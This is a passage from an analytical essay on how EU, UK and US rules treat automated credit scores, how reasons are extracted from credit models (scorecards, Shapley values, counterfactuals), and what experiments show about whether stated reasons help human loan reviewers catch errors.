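The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency that calculated it could deny having made a decision.

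A nominal reviewer therefore doesn't change how the law treats the score. Suppose reviewers at one lender spend a minute on each applicant with a poor score and refuse 995 of every 1,000. Reviewers at another lender study the documents and refuse 920 of every 1,000 such applicants. The first lender almost certainly draws strongly on the score. The second has a better argument that it doesn't, although it still refuses most of these applicants and the Court set no numerical threshold.

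The ruling doesn't ban such scores. Automated decisions remain lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorizes them or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. The ruling also gives lenders an incentive to provide their reviewers with reasons, though it doesn't directly require this. A lender that wants to show that its staff really decide needs evidence that they sometimes depart from the score, and they can do this sensibly only if they have information to judge the score by.

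*SCHUFA* concerned a score from an outside agency. When a lender calculates the score itself, the issue is whether the lender's own decision was solely automated. The Court's reasoning suggests that a signature alone wouldn't be enough to make the decision count as human there either, but the Court didn't rule on that situation.

### The British test

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 contains a similar idea. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes credit scoring. The act also lets lenders make solely automated decisions more freely than before, if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

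The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explains more fully what involvement means in its guidance on AI. It says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation rather than apply it routinely, and consider the available input data and other factors. A lender that showed reviewers only a score would struggle to meet this description, but it might do so without providing reasons if it also showed them the data.

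### Which rules reach the reviewer?

The table compares the rules by who has to understand the system and whether a reviewer must see anything about the individual case.

| Rule | Who has to understand what | Does the reviewer need case-level reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance of April 2026 (not enforceable) | Validators: the model's design and performance. Users: its limitations | No |
| OCC framework of November 2026 (for examiners) | Nobody specifically; explainability is one risk factor | No |
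| Freddie Mac's Bulletin 2025-16 (contractual) | The company: the risks of its AI systems | Apparently not |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (binding once they apply) | The people overseeing the system: its limits and its output | Not explicitly, but probably reasons or some other case-level information |
| *SCHUFA* and Article 22 (binding) | The ruling doesn't set a standard for reviewers | No, but having them may help show that staff really decide |
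| UK test (binding) | Someone must be meaningfully involved in the decision | Not explicitly; the regulator expects reviewers to consider the input data |

Suppose an American bank has five validators who can explain its credit model in detail and 200 reviewers who see only "Refuse: 31% risk of default". The bank tests the model every year, trains the reviewers on its limitations and sends refused applicants accurate notices. This seems consistent with all the American rules in the table. But the reviewers have no right to ask the validators why the model gave an applicant 31%, and the validators, who could explain it, never see the application.

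## How are reasons extracted from a credit model, and do they match what it did?

A lender can read the reasons for a refusal directly from a simple scorecard. For a complex model, it has to calculate them with a separate method, and different methods can give different reasons. Even with a scorecard, the main reason depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

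A scorecard awards points for each characteristic of an applicant and adds them up. To set the points, the lender divides each characteristic into categories and compares how common each category is among past defaulters and among people who repaid. Suppose 30% of defaulters but only 10% of repayers used more than 80% of their available credit. The "weight of evidence" for that category is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. The lender then uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to decide how much each characteristic should count given the others, and converts the results into points.

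In the following example, the lender refuses anyone with fewer than 80 points, and the applicant has 60.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Maximum | Lost against maximum | Average applicant | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 60 | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Length of history | 15 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 30 | 5 | 28 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 130 | 70 | 88 | 28 |

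The main reason for the refusal depends on the baseline. It is credit use if points are counted down from the maximum, because the applicant lost 40 there, but length of history if they are counted from the average applicant's score, because the applicant fell 20 short. Both calculations are correct. This applicant uses a lot of credit, but so do most applicants, whereas such a short history is unusual.

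Regulation B's official commentary gives two examples of how to choose the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for either all applicants or people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The commentary also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. Measuring against the maximum isn't one of the examples, and here it gives a different main reason from the all-applicant average, so a lender might find it hard to defend. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a "principal reason", which leaves the law open to argument.

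### Shapley values

Many newer credit models have no table of points. A gradient-boosted model, for example, adds up the results of hundreds of small decision trees, and the same feature may appear in many of them. To get reasons from such a model, lenders use feature attribution, which divides the model's output among its features. The best-known methods use Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members.

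The calculation starts with a reference applicant, such as an average or approved one. It switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the score. The size of a change may depend on which features have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

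Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S of features that doesn't include j. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j.

In the scorecard example, the average applicant is the reference, so the score starts at 88. Switching length of history to the applicant's value lowers the score by 20 points whichever features have already switched, because the points add up. The four possible groups S have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1, so the Shapley value is −20. The values for credit use and recent applications are −5 and −3. The three values together account for the 28-point gap between the applicant and the average, and they give the same ranking of reasons as the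 last column of the table.

With the maximum as the reference, the same formula gives −40, −25 and −5, which is the other ranking. The lender has to choose the reference before calculating Shapley values, so the values can't be used to decide which comparison is right.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) adapted the method to refused applicants. The procedure uses an approved applicant as the reference, groups related features into factors that an applicant could understand, and reports the factors with the largest contributions. Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed it, and the bank later applied for a patent on it, according to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

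### Interactions and correlated features

When features interact, a Shapley value does not show what would happen if one of them changed. Suppose a model deducts 30 points when an applicant has both high card use and a recent late payment, but nothing for either alone. The Shapley calculation adds the two features in each possible order and assigns the whole deduction to the one added second, so each feature averages −15. A reviewer who discovers that the late payment was a bank error might expect the correction to restore 15 points, but it would restore all 30.

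Correlated features cause a different problem, because a model can spread one fact across many inputs. Suppose late payments lower an applicant's score by 24 points, with 4 points coming from each of six features that count late payments of different lengths on different accounts. If short credit history lowers the score by 5 points through a single feature, it will be listed as the top reason, even though late payments had almost five times the effect. Grouping the six features solves this but makes the reason less specific. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, treat card balance, credit limit and the share of credit in use as one group, because the share in use is the balance divided by the limit. They note that a large contribution from the group doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

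The result also depends on how the method fills in the features that haven't switched yet. Some versions use the values of a fixed reference applicant. Others average over people who resemble the applicant on the features that have already switched. The second approach avoids unrealistic combinations of values, but it can assign part of the score to a feature the model never used, if that feature is correlated with one it did use. This is risky in notices to applicants, because the commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored.

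### Same applicant, same model, different reason

Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit files and a gradient-boosted model to test how much the choice of reference applicants affects the reasons given for a refusal. They compared each refused applicant with 50 who had just passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. The delinquency was the main reason when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of those who had just passed. The main reason changed to use of available credit when the comparison was with those who had just passed and had more similar payment histories, who were using 27% on average.

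Neither answer is wrong, but one might lead a reviewer to check the delinquency record and the other to check the card balance. A lender could show reviewers both results, or at least tell them which comparison group it used.

Reviewers may also need to know how much a fact adds to the rest of the file. Sudjianto and Burakov propose a measure of this. Suppose an applicant's default risk is 10% based on everything except card use, and 20% once card use is included. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the measure is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. It can be small even when the model attributes much of the score to card use, because late payments and recent applications may already reveal the same financial stress.

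An estimate of what a fact reveals about default is close to what a reviewer needs to avoid counting the fact twice. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that it isn't a reason for refusal, because a notice has to describe what lowered the score. In their simulation, the best estimation method worked well for card use and delinquency but less well for features with weak effects. The selective labels problem can also distort the estimates. If the lender's earlier policy refused most heavy card users, those it approved may be unusually safe for applicants with otherwise similar files.

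### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an application that would have altered the decision. The method searches for the set of feature values closest to the applicant's own that falls on the other side of the cutoff.

The applicant in the scorecard example needs 20 more points. Recent applications can supply at most 5. Either of the other two characteristics could supply all 20, so the two changes are equally small if the lender measures them in points. But the applicant might pay down a card in a few months, whereas a longer credit history could take years. To give useful advice, a lender has to measure how difficult each change is, and the model doesn't contain that information. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) separates counterfactuals from "actionable recourse", which covers only steps a person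 can take and so excludes being younger, even though that might reverse a decision.

A counterfactual is most useful to a reviewer when it concerns a figure that may be wrong. Suppose the system would have approved the loan if the card balance had been below $6,000 instead of the $9,000 on the credit report. If the applicant's latest statement shows $5,000, the reviewer knows that the discrepancy affects the decision. If it shows $8,500, the reviewer can correct the figure without expecting a different result. But when all the data are right, a counterfactual gives no evidence on whether the refusal was a mistake.

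### The FinRegLab and Stanford tests

FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford ran the most detailed public test of explanation tools on credit models, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). They used credit bureau data on more than 600,000 Americans who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. They built a logistic regression and a small neural network with 44 features each, and a gradient-boosted model and a larger neural network with 652 each. The models predicted serious card delinquency, a card write-off or bankruptcy within two years.

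Technology companies and the researchers then applied explanation tools to 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk was above a 10% cutoff. Each tool had to identify the four features that contributed most to the refusal. Most of the tools used SHAP, software that estimates Shapley values. Others used LIME, which creates many slightly altered versions of an application, runs them through the model, and fits a simple linear formula to the results nearest the original.

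Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues tested the tools' answers indirectly. In one test, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four features a tool had named. If the model approved many of these people, something else must have caused the refusal. In the other, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted default risk fell. They also counted how many of the four features two tools both named.

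| Models | Tool | Similar applicants approved | Change in default risk | Shared features, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP | 4% | −4 points | 1.8 |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 0.3 |
| Complex | Random features | 33% | 0 | n/a |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 9% | −7 points | 2.4 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 1.1 |
| Logistic regression | Random features | 27% | +1 point | n/a |

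On the complex models, LIME did little better than choosing features at random. It did much better on logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the second test, probably because LIME uses a linear formula and logistic regression is close to linear.

How a tool ranked features also mattered. The SHAP figures in the table are for tools that ranked features by how much they raised the applicant's risk. Two other tools ranked them by the size of the effect in either direction, which can list a strength as a reason for refusal. These two did worse on the complex models, which approved 15% to 24% of the similar applicants.

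Even good tools often selected different features. Much of this disagreement was superficial, since one tool might select the change in all card balances and another the change in store card balances. When Blattner and colleagues grouped features by kind of information, the overlap between SHAP tools on the complex models rose from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four, so almost half of the reasons still differed.

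The reasons were also incomplete. On the complex models, improving the four features given as reasons got at most 15% of the refused applicants approved, even with the best tool. Some applicants were far above the cutoff, and each feature has little effect in a model with hundreds of features. If a reviewer finds that one of the four stated reasons is mistaken, correcting it may therefore not reverse the refusal.

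The tools did worse at finding a realistic path to approval within a year. For the logistic regression, they suggested an average of eight changes, which got 80% of applicants approved. For the gradient-boosted model, they suggested an average of 62 changes, which got 36% approved. The most successful tool got 98% approved, but by suggesting an average of 235 changes. For roughly a third of applicants, a tool's path to approval shared no features with the reasons it had given for the refusal.

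Blattner and colleagues also tested tools on two tasks that matter more to validators than to reviewers. Some tools could identify the features behind much of the gap in results between racial groups. Removing a few of those features made the models less accurate without making them much fairer, and automated searches for fairer models worked better. Some tools could also explain much of how a model's behavior changed on data from a later period, but no tool was best at every task.

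The study is dated, and its models were less refined than those lenders use. The data provider also hid the names of some features, so Blattner and colleagues couldn't test how well lenders turn a tool's output into the reason codes applicants see. In *Trust but Verify* (Gilson, 2022), Blattner was "cautiously optimistic" about the tools, provided lenders choose the right one and keep testing it.

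### What counts as a faithful reason?

Both of the study's tests measured faithfulness, how closely a stated reason matches what drove the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues proved in 2026 that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a model starts every applicant at a 5% default risk. It adds 30 percentage points for a bankruptcy, a foreclosure or both, and 5 percentage points for several recent credit applications. An applicant with all three has a risk of 40%. One explanation tool gives the bankruptcy as the reason, and another gives the recent applications.

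A removal test measures how far the risk falls without the stated reason. Removing the bankruptcy does not change the risk because the foreclosure still adds 30 points, but removing the recent applications lowers it to 35%, so the recent applications rank higher on this test. A sufficiency test measures how much of the risk remains with only the stated reason. The bankruptcy alone gives 35% and the recent applications alone give 10%, so the bankruptcy ranks higher.

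Shanklin and colleagues argue that the two tests check different claims and that neither is defective. One checks whether the result depended on a factor, and the other checks whether the factor was enough to produce the result. To choose between them, the lender has to decide what its explanation is supposed to claim, which depends on how people will use it. More careful measurement can't settle that choice. They examined eight tests in this way, then applied the same analysis to the Wells Fargo procedure. They found that the law on notices and the purposes of notices support some of the choices built into the procedure but leave others open.

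This seems right, and it suggests that reviewers need different tests for different tasks. A reviewer who suspects that the bankruptcy belongs to someone else needs to know whether removing it would change the result, while one who has confirmed the bankruptcy may want to know whether it justifies a refusal by itself. But a lender could use this flexibility to pick whichever test makes its tool look best, so it should choose the test, and write down why, before it sees the results.

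A reviewer who suspects an error can avoid the problem by correcting the data and running the model again. This shows exactly how much the error changed the model's output, however complex the model is. It works only if the reviewer already suspects a particular error, so reasons are still useful for deciding where to look.

### Should lenders use only models they can read?

Some people conclude that lenders should use models that are readable from the start, such as scorecards, logistic regressions, small decision trees, and models that add up a separate curve for each feature. A lender can also restrict a complex model, for example by requiring that more late payments never lower the predicted risk. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reported that lenders, regulators and others were still debating whether to restrict models in advance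 or explain them afterward, and whether later explanations were as good as the information available from traditional models.

The best argument for readable models is that their reasons don't have to be estimated. With a scorecard, the reviewer can see every point. An explanation tool can be right about most applicants and wrong about an unusual one, and unusual applicants are often the ones a reviewer most needs to understand. But even a logistic regression is hard to follow when it has 44 correlated features, and Górski notes that simple models still take some expertise to understand. The applicant in the worked example shows that a lender can know exactly what a model did and still have two defensible main reasons for the decision.

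The main argument for complex models is accuracy. A common measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. In Blattner and colleagues' study, this was 82.0% for the logistic regression and 87.1% for the gradient-boosted model. The complex models also treated demographic groups more equally, and Blattner told Gilson that this was surprising.

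That five-point gap probably overstates how much readability reduces performance, because the gradient-boosted model also had 652 features instead of 44. The small neural network used the same 44 features as the logistic regression and did slightly worse, at 80.2%, although the researchers did little to tune it. Companies in the study built six more models, including one with 20 features that was designed to be easier to interpret and one that restricted the direction of most effects. Blattner and colleagues didn't identify which score belonged to which model, but only one of the six scored below 86.3%, so at least one of the 20-feature and restricted models came within a percentage point of the best result.

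These figures come from card applications made more than a decade ago, so a lender should measure the cost on its own applicants. Suppose a complex model lets the lender replace five defaulters with five repayers in every 1,000 loans. With the earlier example's gain of $2,000 per repaid loan and loss of $8,000 per default, each replacement is worth $10,000, so the complex model earns an extra $50,000 per 1,000 loans. The readable model is the better choice only if its clearer reasons help reviewers make more than five additional replacements per 1,000 loans. That depends on both how accurate the reasons are and how well reviewers use them.

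A lender whose system decides most cases alone gains less from readable reasons, since few reviewers would see them, though it may still want them for validators and for notices to applicants. Where a person reviews every file, giving up a percentage point of accuracy for exact reasons seems much easier to justify, especially if a restricted model provides most of the benefit of a complex one.

### Does the lender owe a justification too?

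Górski argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation isn't enough for a consumer. Explanation tools exist mainly to help developers find faults in their models, and their output means little to most other people. In earlier research that Górski cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of it. A lender that gives this output to a refused applicant may formally comply with the law while telling the person nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

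Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge must set out the facts, the law and the argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided the case. Górski argues that a lender that relies on a score should likewise explain why the facts and the relevant rules support refusing the particular applicant.

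Górski bases this on the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, whose right to an explanation covers the significance and effects of automated processing as well as its logic. Górski also points out that consumers need arguments to respond to if they want to contest a decision. Górski reads the directive broadly and acknowledges that it is still unclear what the explanation must contain.

A lender could write a convincing justification that has nothing to do with why the model refused the applicant. American notices must be accurate partly to prevent this. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender could otherwise give an innocent reason for a discriminatory decision. The risk may grow if lenders use language models to write justifications, as Górski suggests they could in principle. A justification should therefore only supplement a faithful explanation.

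Even when an explanation faithfully reports why a model refused an applicant, the reviewer still has to judge whether the reason is good enough. Suppose a model refuses a 24-year-old with a steady income and large savings, mainly because of a short credit history. If the reviewer can't write a justification for the refusal that takes the savings into account, that is a reason to look at the file again. The model may still be right, because short histories may predict default even among people with savings. The lender's repayment records could show whether they do.

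## Do stated reasons help reviewers catch the system's errors?

Stated reasons sometimes help reviewers catch a system's errors. In field experiments with working loan evaluators, reasons led to better overrides when the evaluators also had plenty of other information about the applicant. Reasons helped lay participants in online experiments much less, and some kinds of reasons seemed to make wrong outputs more convincing.

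### Experiments with working loan evaluators

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators assess each loan application alone, then see an algorithm's recommendation and make a final decision. Some evaluators had limited information about the applicant and others had rich information. Some also saw the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation.

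Evaluators working with the algorithm made better final decisions than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to the abstract of *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* on Lu's research page, disclosing the algorithm's rationale made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information and less valuable when they had limited information. Evaluators with limited information have few facts to compare with the rationale, which may explain why disclosure made the collaboration less valuable for them.

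Lu told ASU News that disclosure made evaluators' overrides more selective without substantially increasing how often they disagreed with the algorithm. The same number of overrides could therefore correct more errors and create fewer.

In the experiment, collaboration reduced wrong refusals without adding many risky approvals. Lenders normally can't observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the reliability of the finding on wrong refusals depends on how the researchers determined this.

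The evaluators' most useful cue was what the researchers call "self-contradiction", when the factors behind a recommendation seem inconsistent. For instance, an algorithm might recommend refusal but list a steady income, a small loan relative to that income and a good record with other lenders as the most influential factors. Seeing these factors gives an evaluator a reason to look again that the recommendation alone would not.

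The algorithm can be right even when its stated reasons seem to contradict its decision. Suppose the three factors shown to the evaluator raise an applicant's score by 25 points in total, and 60 minor factors each lower it by half a point. The net effect is −5 points, which could be enough for a refusal even though everything the evaluator sees favors approval. But such an applicant may well be close to the cutoff, where errors are more common, which might explain why the contradiction worked as a cue.

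Evaluators also disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but this difference didn't improve the final decisions, and too much disagreement made them worse. Reviewers therefore need a better reason to override the system than that they would have decided differently.

All the evaluators committed to their own judgment before they saw the algorithm's. This may have helped them notice conflicts, so a lender whose reviewers see the recommendation first might get weaker results.

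### Reasons and information together

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment at a large Asian microlender, a company that makes very small loans. According to *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025), some evaluators saw 12 items that lenders commonly use, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and visits to malls and hospitals.

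| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | Its usual data | 12.8% |
| People alone | About 70 items | 10.6% |
| AI alone | About 70 items | 5.2% |
| People with the AI and its explanations | About 70 items | 3.1% |

Most of the drop in the default rate came from the AI. The rate was 5.4 percentage points lower when the AI decided alone than when people decided alone, and a further 2.1 points lower when people worked with the AI and saw its explanations. People did no better than the AI when they had only the extensive information or only the explanations.

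The default rate is an incomplete measure because reviewers can lower it by refusing more people. Suppose an AI approves 1,000 loans and 52 default. If reviewers refused 26 of those defaulters along with 136 people who would have repaid, the default rate would fall from 5.2% to 3.1% (26 of 838). If the lender gains $2,000 per repaid loan and loses $8,000 per default, as in the earlier example, it would avoid $208,000 in losses but forgo $272,000 in gains. Wang and colleagues measured both correct approvals and correct refusals, so their result is more reassuring.

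Lu and Zhang based their design on the theory that people think quickly and intuitively until something prompts them to analyze a problem slowly. They expected that a large amount of information could prompt this analysis, and so could the AI's explanation, which evaluators could treat as an example to follow. They found that when evaluators had both, they connected newly available features with others they had overlooked, and that this could correct the AI's mistakes.

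The result also fits a simpler explanation, that a reason directs the reviewer to part of the file and the rest of the file lets the reviewer check that reason. The AI's decisions had a gender gap because it relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men. Evaluators who saw both the explanations and the extensive information narrowed the gap. With only the 12 standard items, they would have had difficulty judging whether gaming helped predict repayment once income and spending were known.

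The two papers share two authors, a research grant and nearly the same combination of treatments, so they may draw on the same experiment. It seems safer to count them as one result than as two that confirm each other.

Lenders can also prompt reviewers to think harder without giving them more reasons. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* lists two further microlending experiments by Lu and other colleagues. In one, encouraging evaluators to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances improved accuracy. In the other, presenting evaluators as the primary authority led them to process information more deeply and use the AI's recommendations more selectively.

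### How good do overrides have to be?

In online experiments, researchers can deliberately include wrong recommendations and measure how often people accept them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pilot of this kind with 121 lay participants. Each participant decided on 12 applications from LendingClub data, and the AI was wrong on four of them. One group saw only the AI's recommendations. Another also saw the predicted profit or loss from each choice, and a third saw how important each feature was to the model.

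Participants followed wrong recommendations 62.0% of the time with no explanation, 62.5% with feature importance and 70.9% with predicted outcomes. The differences weren't statistically significant. Most of the apparent increase came from predicted losses. When the display showed a loss, participants followed 80.6% of recommendations, compared with 70.7% for similar cases in the group without explanations.

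The feature importance scores had little chance of helping reviewers find a strange inference in one applicant's file. They described the whole model, so they were the same for every applicant.

The pilot also shows how well reviewers have to distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Overrides reduce the number of errors if e × h > (1 − e) × f, or

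h/f > (1 − e)/e

Across the three groups, participants overrode 35.1% of wrong recommendations and 18.4% of right ones, so the ratio of these rates (h/f) was about 1.9. Because a third of the recommendations were wrong, the ratio had to exceed 2 for overrides to improve accuracy. Participants' overall accuracy was 66.1%, slightly below the 66.7% they would have achieved by always agreeing with the AI.

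A lender's system would presumably be more accurate, which makes the test harder to pass. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, h/f would have to exceed 9. In 1,000 decisions, reviewers with the pilot's override rates would correct 35 of the 100 errors and create about 166 new ones. Real reviewers would probably override a more accurate system less often, but they would still need to be much better than the participants at choosing which decisions to override.

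Stated reasons reduce errors most reliably when they raise the ratio of the override rate for wrong recommendations to the override rate for right ones. If they only make the system more convincing, reviewers will override fewer recommendations, both right and wrong. In the pilot, participants who saw predicted outcomes overrode 29.1% of wrong recommendations and 16.2% of right ones, which left the ratio at about 1.8.

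### Comparing kinds of explanation

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four kinds of explanation in an online experiment. Each of the 288 participants decided on eight loan requests. Depending on the condition, they had no AI, an AI without explanations, or an AI with one of these:

- examples of similar applicants;
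- the contribution of each feature;
- an if-then rule that led to the prediction;
- a counterfactual, showing what change would have reversed the prediction.

Participants were no more accurate with feature contributions than with the other kinds of assistance. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, even though participants found them harder to understand. But they increased reliance and reduced mental effort mainly when the AI was right, so they seem to have reduced under-reliance. This doesn't show that they helped anyone catch an error.

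The participants seem to have considered the explanations. They gave them more weight than the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, but less than the details of the loan request. People who scored high on enjoyment of hard thinking were no more accurate than those who scored low.

Lay participants may lack the knowledge to test a reason. An underwriter may know that several credit checks in one week can mean someone is comparing mortgage offers, but most people wouldn't. Cau and Spano describe a related finding by Wang and Yin (2022), who studied predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime. When people knew something about the task, feature contributions did more to help them understand the model and adjust their trust in it.

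The online experiments may therefore understate how much reasons would help underwriters. But experience could make people less willing to consider the system's advice. Lu told the W. P. Carey School of Business that experienced people and experts often resist AI because they don't know how it reached its results.

### When a reason only persuades

A persuasive explanation can mislead even experienced people. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* appears to describe the same study, by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. Simple recommendations to pass or reject a proposal brought the evaluators' decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding an explanation written by a language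 model removed the improvement.

The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who saw an explanation were more willing to reject ideas. They advanced fewer that the experts would have rejected, but also turned down substantially more that the experts would have advanced. The experts could have been wrong, and judging an idea isn't the same as judging a borrower. But the same pattern may hold in lending, since participants in Jakubik and colleagues' pilot seemed most likely to follow the AI when it predicted a loss.

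Wang and colleagues found the opposite for refusals, perhaps partly because of the form the reasons took. If a list shows that an applicant lost 20 points for a short credit history but gained 18 for savings, the reviewer can see that the evidence conflicts. A fluent paragraph supporting refusal might mention only the credit history, or argue that the savings matter little. The reviewer would then lose the cue that seems to have helped the loan evaluators most.

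Beyond lending, Jakubik and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, along with two experiments, as evidence that explanations don't necessarily improve people's decisions with AI. They describe earlier findings on reliance as inconclusive, with a tendency toward more over-reliance.

Two experiments suggest why stated reasons may not help reviewers catch errors. Lai and Tan (2019) found that people followed an AI significantly more often when it gave explanations, even when those explanations contained random content. Random content can make people trust an output more, but it can't help them judge whether the output is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at detecting its mistakes than people who couldn't, probably because they had too much information to process. Lu and Zhang's evaluators did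 better with more information, perhaps because they assessed loans for a living.

### Reading too much into a reason

Reviewers can also misuse an accurate reason. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when they wanted to know something it didn't show, they often invented a plausible answer without realizing it. For example, some saw a curve of how an applicant's score would change with one feature and treated it as evidence of that feature's importance.

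A reviewer could easily make a similar mistake with a list of the top four reasons for a refusal. The applicant's recent overdrafts may have been the model's fifth most important factor. Because they aren't on the list, the reviewer might conclude that the model didn't consider them and count them against the applicant a second time.

Giving people more explanations may not correct their misunderstandings. Xuan and colleagues gave interviewees a dashboard of explanations and a chatbot that could choose a suitable one for each question, but neither reliably corrected what they had misunderstood. The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, then offers one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, this second chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognize unsupported conclusions.

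The experiment tested the understanding of participants who stood in for applicants. It did not test reviewers or loan decisions. But a lender could try a simpler version of the idea by adding a note under each list of reasons saying that other factors may also have affected the score.

### Will reviewers look at the reasons?

Reviewers may prefer not to see a reason that makes a profitable decision uncomfortable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), online participants acted as loan officers and decided how a private American lender would allocate real $10,000 loans. An AI had rated one of two borrowers as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Participants could choose whether to see its prediction and, separately, an explanation. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 only if the borrower repaid.

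In *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to want the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and sex, so participants don't seem to have been avoiding extra reading. Chan interprets the result as willful ignorance, because the explanation might have revealed that the profitable choice was discriminatory.

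Some explanations revealed that the AI had rated borrowers as riskier because of race and sex. When participants learned this, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the two borrowers equally. This relative increase of 40.6% implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%.

These participants had found a problem with the recommendation, but not an error in predicting repayment. The AI's choice was still the most profitable, so a lender that judged overrides only by their financial results would count these overrides as mistakes. A real lender that penalized applicants for their race or sex would break the law. Its reviewers would more likely see a proxy for sex, such as online gaming, and would have to work out the connection themselves.

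When given the option, other participants penalized people who accepted biased recommendations. They took 13.3% of the earnings of those with the repayment bonus, and their penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and sex affected the result.

The bonuses were tiny, and a loan officer's pay and reputation might have a stronger effect in either direction. But the experiment suggests that a lender shouldn't rely on reviewers to press a button for an explanation. It could display the reasons automatically, although reviewers would then also see any reasons that were merely persuasive.

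### Valuing a reason correctly

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict with fairness, and participants still undervalued explanations. The AI had labeled a borrower with a two-year employment gap high-risk, and participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate, which made the gap harmless.

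Learning about the certificate should have made the explanation more valuable to participants. Before that, the gap looked like a good reason for the label, so learning that the gap had caused it would have given them little reason to reject it. Afterward, the explanation could change their decision, because they should disregard the label if the gap had caused it but take it seriously if something else had.

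Instead, the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the experimenters guided them through the logic, in which case it increased by 23.7%. Participants apparently treated the private fact as a substitute for the explanation, although they needed both to judge the label.

Underwriters often face the same problem with soft information. An underwriter who learns that an applicant missed payments during a hospital stay still has to find out whether the missed payments caused the refusal. A lender could train its reviewers to check this whenever they have information the system lacks.

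### Would reasons help mortgage underwriters?

None of these experiments tested mortgage underwriting. The working evaluators handled microloans, possibly at a single company, and the online participants weren't responsible for any loans.

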